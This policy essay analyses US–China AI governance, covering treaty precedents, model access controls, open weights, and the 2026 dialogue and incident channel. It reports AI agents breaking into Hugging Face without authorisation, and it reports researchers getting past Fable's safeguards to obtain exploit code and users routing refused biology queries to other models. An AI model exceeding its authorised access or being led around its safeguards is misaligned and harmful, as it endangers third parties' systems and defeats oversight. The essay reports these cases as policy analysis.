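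Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection of any site on another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. No government has done so since the convention took effect in 1997. The accuser would have to act on secret intelligence, might find nothing, and could expect a similar demand in return. In 2018, when Britain accused Russia of poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal with a nerve agent, it asked the inspectors to identify the poison but did not ask them to search Russia. Negotiators on AI should therefore not depend too much on a right to inspect suspicious sites. Governments find routine or random visits easier to use because they involve no accusation.

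Syria joined the convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had kept using sarin and chlorine. Removing most of a stockpile during a civil war was impressive, but the convention did not prevent further chemical attacks by a government that was willing to lie and had Russian protection.

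Resolution 1540 is the precedent that applies most directly to terrorists. The Security Council passed it unanimously in 2004, months after Abdul Qadeer Khan's smuggling network was exposed. Khan had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s and later sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The resolution requires every country, whether or not it has signed the weapons treaties, to ban private groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to guard and control the materials. A committee collects reports and arranges help but has no inspectors.

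A similar resolution on AI would probably be easier to pass than a limit on frontier models, because the Security Council's permanent members would have to give up little. It could require countries to make gene-synthesis companies screen their orders and sellers of advanced models check their customers. Poor countries would need help to comply, and a hostile country could pass the required laws and ignore them.

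### Restricting who can use a model

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can choose its customers. Anthropic chose which organisations got early access to Mythos and gave them $100 million in usage credits. Ferguson calls this project a threat to Anthropic's competitors disguised as altruism. OpenAI was not part of the project, but it later offered GPT-5.5 first to "critical cyber defenders". A precaution can still be useful when the company taking it profits, but Anthropic alone chose who got protection first.

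On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small number of trusted partners. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the American government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from both models, including those inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it shut out all its customers, Americans included.

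Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The letter seems to have imposed a licensing requirement rather than an outright ban. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew it, he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for exports of the models. His wording covered "deemed exports", the legal term for sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States.

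Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains what prompted the order. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic says that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had good reason to play down the problem. But if the account is accurate, any abilities the order withheld were available elsewhere.

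The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Lutnick said officials had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic added a filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often, which hinders people who write or defend software.

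The episode is good evidence that a government can restrict a hosted model within hours, which it could never do with one whose weights have been published. It also shows a risk in the bargain that a non-proliferation regime would offer, since a foreign government that gave up open-weight models for guaranteed American access might have lost that access on a Friday evening without notice. Anthropic wants a law that lets the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process. A regime would need a similar process for foreign customers, with notice and a right of appeal.

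Identity checks are less disruptive than cutting off whole countries. Hendrycks and colleagues would let verified virologists ask questions that an anonymous user couldn't. But users can go elsewhere, as did the operator who passed refused biology questions to other companies' models. American and Chinese companies would have to apply comparable checks, and so would need some agreement on what to test. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

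### Protecting weights, screening genes and repairing software

Access controls are useless if someone steals the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues would protect the weights against terrorists and ideologically motivated staff, but not against the best foreign intelligence services, because they think that would take years of extreme effort. They say Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and that removing them would send that talent abroad. They also think that publishing the weights may be far more dangerous than having a rival superpower steal them. That makes sense for terrorism, since a government that stole a model would probably keep it secret. It is less reassuring to anyone worried about the balance of power, and other thieves could then try to steal the model from that government too.

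Companies that make DNA to order can screen each request by comparing it with the genes of dangerous organisms and checking who is asking. This works whether the customer used an open AI model, a closed one or none. Many large suppliers already screen, but an attacker needs only one that doesn't. The United States and China both have major suppliers, so a shared legal standard would cover much of the market without either government having to inspect the other's AI. Screening would not stop someone who already had access to a pathogen, as Bruce Ivins did.

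Faster repairs protect software from attack, much as vaccines protect people from disease. Suppose defenders get a model six months before attackers and fix every flaw it finds at once, but their customers still have to install the updates. If 10% of the remaining customers do so each week, about 6% will still be exposed after 26 weeks. If only 3% do so each week, 45% will be, and reaching 6% will take about 21 months. Helping hospitals and water companies install updates sooner could therefore protect them as much as holding back a model for another 15 months, without requiring an agreement with anyone.

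Governments can help by sharing information about the software flaws they find. An American executive order of 2 June set up a clearinghouse for such flaws, and Anthropic has promised to join it. Sharing with Beijing would be harder, because intelligence services on both sides use unpatched flaws to spy.

### Catching the attackers

Attribution, or working out who carried out an attack, matters because a government that expects to be identified can be deterred, and because it keeps a criminal's attack from starting a war. Hosted models make attribution easier. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, partly so that it can investigate misuse, whereas a gang that runs a model on its own server leaves no record with the developer. Biological attacks can be much harder to trace. The FBI took almost seven years to name Ivins as the sender of the anthrax letters. A group like Aum Shinrikyo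 might not care about punishment, but identifying its members after a first failed attempt would still make them easier to stop.

Arresting people often requires help from the country where they live. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of REvil, a ransomware gang, at the request of the United States. An American official said that one of them was responsible for the previous year's attack on the Colonial fuel pipeline. Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later, and the cooperation soon ended. So rivals can police criminals together when both find it useful, but they may stop when tensions are high and a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

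The United States and China have said they share the aim. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Bessent announced a protocol on best practices to keep malicious non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. China confirmed only an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Brookings (2026). Joint policing could start with modest requests, such as preserving the records of a server used in an attack. Each government would have to accept that the other might use such requests to hunt dissidents or protect its own spies.

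### Should companies publish the weights of powerful models?

Most of these tools work better if dangerous models stay closed, which is why open weights cause so much disagreement. Opponents argue that publishing weights can't be undone, so any dangerous ability researchers discover later will already be widely available. Hendrycks and colleagues want an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

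Bessent went much further in November 2026, claiming that any AI-based attack seen today comes from Chinese models that have spread around the world, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos* ("Scott Bessent Says AI-Based Attacks Come from Models"). This is false. Open models are hard to police, but criminals have also used closed ones, and Anthropic has documented serious attacks by people using Claude.

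The best argument for open weights is that if only closed models are available, a few companies and two governments decide who may use one of the most important technologies in the world, and on what terms. The June suspension made that concern concrete. Shivam points out that businesses in countries such as India use open models to control their own data and costs. A government that can switch off another country's software also has a weapon of sorts, even if it never means to use it.

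Supporters of open models also point to their value for defenders. Independent researchers can study an open model closely, and a hospital can use one without sending its patients' records abroad. Filters on closed models sometimes block legitimate security work. Ferguson cites the argument that an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender must fix them all. This is a reason to fear the spread of attack tools, but also to give small organisations good defensive ones.

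Open weights spread power less than their supporters sometimes suggest. Someone who downloads a model still can't train the next one, and running a hundred thousand copies takes a data centre. But open weights give users an alternative when a supplier refuses service, even if the model isn't the best available.

American law may also limit what Washington can do. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but would build free-speech protections into any licensing system. As of mid-October the United States had not banned Chinese open-weight models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, instead describes a mix of bans on government purchases, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models.

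A general ban on open weights would sacrifice many benefits and block many harmless models. A narrow rule seems easier to defend. Governments could require tests before publication and hold back a model only if it gave substantial new help with mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks. For cyberattacks, a delay of several months might be enough if defenders used the time to repair their systems. Vaccines and stocks of protective equipment take much longer to prepare, so a model that could guide a novice through making a contagious virus would have to stay closed for years.

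## Do the US–China talks on AI amount to détente?

Rules on testing models, securing their weights or screening gene orders would work much better if the United States and China applied them together. Their leaders have discussed AI at at least five meetings since 2023. By early December 2026, the two governments had announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but they had not agreed to limit any model, weapon or stock of chips.

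| Meeting | What came of it on AI | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, California, November 2023 | A decision to start government talks on AI risks | Separate statements |
| Geneva, May 2024 | First formal talks, with no agreement | Separate statements |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | White House statement, echoed in a Chinese summary |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A new round of government talks | Announcements with few details |
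| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | White House fact sheet and a one-page Chinese statement |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI should stay under human control; by the American account, this includes military decisions | Chinese statement for the general point; a television interview for the military one |

### From Woodside to Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Kissinger and Allison had hoped the meeting would start talks on AI, and it did. The Los Angeles Times reports that Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced that the two countries needed a "red phone" for AI emergencies.

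Their officials met in Geneva the following May and made no progress. According to four people who attended, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. The newspaper names only one participant, an American called Daniel Remler, so Chinese officials may remember the meeting differently. But their complaint was predictable, because the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China 19 months earlier and was now asking China to discuss the dangers of systems that need those chips.

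In Lima that November, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes these words from the White House statement and reports that an official Chinese summary echoed them. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, called the agreement "a breaking of the seal".

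The promise covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons, although the Los Angeles Times describes it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Either government could keep its word and still use AI to search for signs of an incoming attack or to rank a president's options. Erica Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, argues in War on the Rocks that using AI in these earlier steps is dangerous too. Some language models, including DeepSeek's, have been more inclined to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises, and a model used for early warning might produce false evidence of a threat. She also says a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in spring 2026.

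Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but that they didn't seem very interested.

### What changed after Mythos

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. By the time Trump flew to Beijing in May, his staff were quietly exploring an emergency channel, though one senior official said they had not decided how formal it should be. The two leaders agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). They also agreed to a new round of AI talks. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that few details had emerged by July.

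Fudan University's centre on AI governance (2026) was more positive, crediting the Beijing meeting with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue and calling the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

Chow's article also quotes Jeannette Chu, who used to handle export controls at the American embassy in Beijing, on a less friendly reason for talking. She said that dialogue shows Washington what China is doing with AI and where it is vulnerable, and she mentioned exploiting those vulnerabilities. Diplomats have always learned about their rivals this way, but a Chinese official who read her remarks would have one more reason to send delegates who know little and say little.

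Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked out the next step with Vice-Premier He Lifeng in September, at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. American officials proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency". When Xi came to Washington a few days later, the two leaders approved a version of the proposal.

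The governments described the result differently. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's promise to hold the next exchange "by November 2026" and set up a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese statement kept the term AI and put more weight on shared principles. It said that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent misuse, and that "AI must be kept under human control".

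China's foreign ministry also said that the two countries' armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The memorandum may matter as much as the AI channel, because an AI system that causes a crisis will probably do so through a ship, an aircraft or a computer network that the armed forces already watch.

Trump played all of this down. At the summit, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’* (2026). As Xi flew home, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to slow the Americans down because they were ahead.

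### What did the leaders agree in Shenzhen?

Bessent was more enthusiastic. On 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, he said the new dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times reported that he expected the two sides to discuss how to keep human judgment in command of AI. But he warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

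Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. After returning to Washington, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relays the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control. It does not mention weapons or armed forces when discussing AI.

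Bessent's wording is also inconsistent. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first refers to "any military decisions" and then says that "no major military operation" should start without a person. The first wording might forbid a drone that picks its own targets, while the second would let a general approve an operation and then leave 10,000 such drones to carry it out. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An Algorithm Must Not Decide on Life and Death"), on the Czech site Centrum.cz, also asks whether approving a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each attack. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

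There is no strong reason to think Bessent made the promise up, since it resembles the Lima statement and fits what Xi says in public. But only one side has described it, and in two versions, so neither government has much to hold the other to.

Trump also promised at the White House on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but he did not say what these would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He had rejected global regulation of AI at the Shenzhen summit the day before, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. The two positions are compatible if he objects only to rules that many countries write together. Xi, by contrast, wants the United Nations to take a leading role.

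The dialogue may not have taken place. Bessent and He did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen, and the status of the dialogue and the channel was unclear in early December, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which summarises the South China Morning Post.

### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

Journalists often compare the AI channel to the red telephone of the Cold War, though the first Washington–Moscow hotline used teleprinters. The two governments agreed to set it up in 1963, after some messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken many hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. Their memorandum dealt mostly with practical matters, such as the route of the cable and the equipment at each end. It required each government to deliver messages promptly to its leader but did not restrict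 what either could do.

The hotline proved useful anyway. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, and American carriers launched aircraft to help it. Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where the aircraft were going and why, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow the day before SALT I. Their warships had spent the 1960s following, crowding and sometimes hitting each other. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The agreement required naval officers to keep clear of the other side's formations, signal their intentions, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. Each side also had to give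 three to five days' warning of activities that might endanger shipping or aircraft. Officers from both navies reviewed incidents at annual meetings, which continued with little interruption through the tense early 1980s.

| | Hotline, 1963 | Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | AI incident channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Signed memorandum with a technical annex | Signed agreement | Separate public statements |
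| Users | National leaders | Naval officers and attachés | Not announced |
| When they use it | Any emergency the leaders choose | Encounters at sea and planned hazards | "SI incidents", undefined |
| Conduct it rules out | None | Dangerous manoeuvres and simulated attacks | None |
| Limits on weapons | None | None | None |

Lonergan classes all of these as confidence-building measures. The AI dialogue and channel have no means of verification or enforcement, and they would not limit either country's AI development or change the balance of power between the two. She doubts that arms control on AI is possible for now. The great powers have shown little interest in new treaties since New START expired, AI has too many civilian uses, and neither government wants to give up a technology whose military value it can't yet judge.

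She is right about the category, but it includes very different measures. A hotline only carries messages, whereas the Incidents at Sea Agreement made captains give up some existing practices. The United States and China have had non-binding rules for encounters at sea since 2014, but they have nothing similar for AI agents that enter each other's computer networks.

Lonergan also describes how such measures can grow. The hotline helped lead to Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both countries in 1987, and in 2013 the two governments extended the centers' work to crises over computer networks. In October 2016, Barack Obama used the system to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. That warning may have had some effect, but it couldn't undo the thefts and leaks Russian hackers had already carried out. Governments can easily abandon voluntary measures. Russia announced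 in 2023 that it would stop sharing military information under the Vienna Document, a set of confidence-building rules for Europe. Lonergan points out that even such a breach is informative, because a government that stops following a routine may be preparing something worse.

The AI channel is useful only if both governments answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has tended to withhold military contacts when it is angry, which is when Washington considers them most necessary. The AI channel will have the same problem unless the two governments agree not to treat incident notices as favours they can withhold.

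The US–China channel on AI isn't late yet, at least by the standard of the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. Moscow accepted the idea that April, the two governments signed the memorandum in June, and the line opened at the end of August. On the same timetable, the United States and China would sign a memorandum on the AI channel around 10 December 2026 and open it in February 2027.

### What would an incident channel need?

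In 1963 each government controlled its own missiles and could expect to learn quickly if one went off by accident. AI incidents will often begin inside a private company, which may not notice them for days. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026, but the company did not learn that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its technical report on the incident. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, Beijing would have had a week to draw its own conclusions before Washington could tell it anything.

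Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, therefore thinks each government first needs a domestic system that requires large AI companies to report serious incidents. He told VOA that the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff dedicated to the job. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, made a similar proposal at a forum in Hong Kong. He called for mandatory incident reporting and said the two countries should align their definitions of AI accidents and decide which ones they must report.

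The threshold is the hardest of these to negotiate. Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's, and the same is true of an agent that broke into a Chinese company's server and only copied a few files.

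With a low threshold, the two sides would exchange notices often and learn how the other's staff behave, but they might miss an important warning among trivial ones. A high threshold avoids this, but then the first message might come in the middle of a real crisis, between officials who had never dealt with each other. They could use two levels, with technical staff exchanging routine reports and leaders hearing only about emergencies. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, proposes something close to the second level, in which both presidents would quickly hear of any incident that affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

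Sisson also separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has an obvious reason to report an accident, because it wants to avoid retaliation. It has much less reason to report an attack by its own spies, and it might describe one as an accident if they were caught. The country that received the notice would have to check it against its own computer records, so a useful notice would include details that help that country find and remove the agent, such as the accounts it used.

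Those details also make governments nervous. A company that explains how its agent got into a ministry reveals what its model can do, and the ministry reveals a weakness if it asks for help. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension, depending on how the two sides protect sensitive information. The superpowers solved an easier version of this problem in 1971, because they could warn each other without explaining how their warheads worked. They agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident involving a possible nuclear explosion that could create a risk of war.

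Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Neither government has since published an answer. It is also unclear who would staff the channel. Bessent and He, who have handled the talks, are responsible mainly for the economy, and a finance ministry is an unusual place to send an urgent warning about an AI system that is out of control.

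### Would a country that is behind accept a limit?

Niall Ferguson's proposal for a détente based on arms control depends on China accepting limits while it trails the United States. He admits that Soviet leaders did not feel ready to discuss limits on missiles until they had caught up, but he thinks China's position is more dangerous than the Soviet Union's was. He argues that American leaders showed restraint when only they had the atomic bomb, and that Xi has little reason to expect the same from Trump. In his view, China should want an agreement now because it might suffer a disastrous cyberattack before its own models are good enough to prevent or answer one.

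Ferguson also thinks that a frightened China might act first. He most fears a move against Taiwan, because of TSMC's chip factories there. Without invading, China could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and dare the United States to stop it. That gives Washington its own reason to reduce the pressure. Ferguson adds that the United States has used up a large share of some munitions in its war with Iran and now spends more on interest than on defence, so it can't easily sustain an open-ended arms race.

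Ferguson's comparison of 2026 to the years from 1945 to 1949 weakens his argument. The Soviet Union was behind then and, by his reasoning, should have wanted an agreement, yet it rejected the Baruch Plan. Being vulnerable gave Stalin a reason to build a bomb. As evidence that Beijing feels insecure, Ferguson cites an article in which Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, calls for more research into the risks of frontier technologies and for special protection of "national strategic assets". But Chen seems to be recommending better defences, which China can build without negotiating.

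A weaker country sometimes accepts limits. The Soviet Union signed the test ban in 1963, when it had far fewer missiles than the United States, because the treaty did not stop it from catching up. The kind of limit China is asked to accept therefore matters a great deal. If both countries froze their AI programmes, the United States would keep its lead for as long as the freeze lasted. If they agreed on a ceiling at about the level of the best American models, China could keep advancing until it reached the ceiling, while American companies would have to stop at once. China would have good reasons to accept the ceiling and reject the freeze, and the United States would have good reasons to do the opposite. SALT I could freeze missile launchers partly because neither side was so far behind overall that the gap would have decided a war.

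Officials on both sides suspect a trick of this kind. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". Remler, who led AI policy at Biden's State Department, worries that China is the one setting a trap. The newspaper describes a pattern in which Beijing gets better terms by saying it is behind, and cites as examples China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its cyber talks with the Obama administration.

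The two governments don't agree on what they are competing for. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies says that the United States is focused on artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can do any intellectual task a person can, and China on using AI throughout its economy. If he is right, Beijing may see little reason to make sacrifices to slow a race that only American companies are running. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment described a suspicion among some Americans that China's focus on applications is a "fake out" for a secret programme in the mountains, but most of the insiders the newspaper consulted think China's stated priorities are genuine.

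### How far ahead would Washington need to be?

Many Americans would rather widen their country's lead in AI than give it up in negotiations. In a policy paper of 14 May 2026, which Ferguson quotes, Anthropic called for the United States "to lock in a 12-24 month lead in frontier capabilities". It wants stronger chip controls and action against distillation, and says these could give American companies about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Both policies would also help Anthropic commercially.

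Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since given a safety argument for the same lead. He wrote in September that American companies can slow down to make their models safer, but only by as much as they are ahead, because Chinese projects that have not slowed would otherwise overtake them.

Independent testers find that the best closed models are roughly four to eight months ahead of the best open-weight ones, many of which are Chinese. That is a shorter lead than Anthropic wants. Trump claims a lead of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". He may be boasting, but he could also be counting unreleased American models, which public tests leave out.

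The size of the American lead matters to Amodei because it determines roughly how long American companies could slow down before Chinese companies caught up. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and its companies drop to half speed. If Chinese companies carry on as before, they gain half a month every month and draw level after 16 months. A 24-month lead would last four years. But if Chinese companies depend partly on copying American ones, as Arbel and Tokson argue, an American slowdown would slow them too. If Chinese companies dropped to three-quarters speed, the eight-month lead would last 32 months.

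Zilan Qian, of the research organisation GovAI, reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people in Washington told her the United States should get further ahead of China so that it could be more comfortable slowing down. When she asked how far would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the problem is largely psychological. Tests have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones over the past year, yet Americans keep hearing that China is catching up or about to win, often because someone has mistaken a Chinese goal for an achievement.

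This seems right about the politics, but the worry has some basis. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials in early 2025, which is some reason to distrust the latest benchmark. A better objection to seeking a safe lead is that the methods for getting one make an agreement harder. The subject of chip controls derailed the Geneva talks. The controls of 16 November on remote access to American chips came three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed them. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization told Global Times that the United States must take concrete steps to deal with the "negative factors" it had introduced.

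Bessent says the competition for supremacy has nothing to do with the understanding on military AI. He has a point, since neither country should want a machine to start a war on its own. That shared interest is a sound basis for a hotline or a rule about human control, but it won't produce a limit on frontier models, where competition is the obstacle. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suspects the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the current relationship allows.

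### What further steps would count as détente?

The broader US–China relationship has eased. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But détente requires limits as well as talks and crisis channels, and the two countries have no agreed limits on AI. Historians don't usually date the US–Soviet détente from the 1963 hotline, because both countries spent years adding missiles after it was set up.

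The easiest next step, which would still be confidence-building, would be to finish what the leaders have already announced. The two governments could sign a memorandum that names the offices at each end of the AI channel and defines an incident, and then exchange regular test messages, as Washington and Moscow did. Wu Xinbo, of Fudan University, said after the Shenzhen meeting that working teams should now strengthen communication so that the leaders' understandings take effect. The governments could also put the point about military decisions into a joint text, which should state whether a person must approve each attack and whether the rule covers nuclear early warning.

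Rules of conduct like those of 1972 would go further. Each government could promise, for instance, not to send autonomous agents into the other's nuclear command networks or hospitals, and technical staff could meet once a year to review suspected violations. This would be a concession, because intelligence services on both sides would like to keep the option of using such agents. Neither government could fully verify the other's compliance, though each could search its own networks for intruders.

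A limit on AI development would be the clearest sign of détente, and the two sides are closer than they seem on one possible subject for such a limit. Amodei has called for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy in China, rejected Amodei's general call to slow down and said that "development is paramount". But he also said that restrictions should target systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. These fears overlap, and a narrow rule about such systems would not affect most of China's industry.

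Writing it would be difficult. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned at the same forum that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. Inspectors can also count chips much more easily than they can tell who or what is designing the next model. The two governments might therefore begin by notifying each other of very large training runs, and add a limit once they had seen how accurate the notices were. In the meantime, they could cooperate against criminals and terrorists, since neither would have to slow its AI development to do so.

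Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their staff could draft a one-sentence joint statement on military AI in an afternoon, and it would show whether Xi agrees with Bessent's account of what Xi promised.
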